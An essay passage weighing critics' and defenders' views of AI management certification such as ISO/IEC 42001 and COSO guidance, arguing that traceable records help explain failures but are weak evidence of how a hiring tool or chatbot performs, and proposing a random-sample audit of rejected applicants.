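Critics of certification object that a company can get a certificate by writing good policies and holding the right meetings, even if its AI works poorly. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to this objection because it sets no maximum error rate for a hiring tool or a chatbot. The pollution audits in Gujarat show that records can be very inaccurate.

Defenders reply that documents make failures traceable. Without a record of each change to its assistant, the bank might find a leak and not know whether the developer's new model or its own edit had caused it. Documents can also expose a problem that the company didn't intend to reveal, as the changed survey answers at Anthropic did.

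COSO describes its aim as "traceability, not paperwork", and wants records to show what a company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. It also warns against keeping so many records that they cancel out the time the AI saves. That aim seems right, but COSO's paper also recommends many policies, committees, registers and dashboards. A small company that adopted them all might produce the paperwork that critics complain about.

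A certifier could check whether an employer's records are useful by choosing 20 rejected applicants at random and asking the employer to show, for each one, the score, the version of the tool, the person who approved that version and the last test before the decision. An employer that can do this within a day has useful records. If it can trace only three of the 20 decisions, the certifier should record a serious fault, even if the employer has a 60-page AI policy.

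Traceable records don't make a tool fair or accurate. The warehouse company could have recorded October's update perfectly and kept rejecting women at the higher rate. So the critics are right that a certificate is weak evidence of how a system performs, and a buyer should also ask for recent test results. But the records are worth having, because without them even a good auditor may be unable to explain a bad result.
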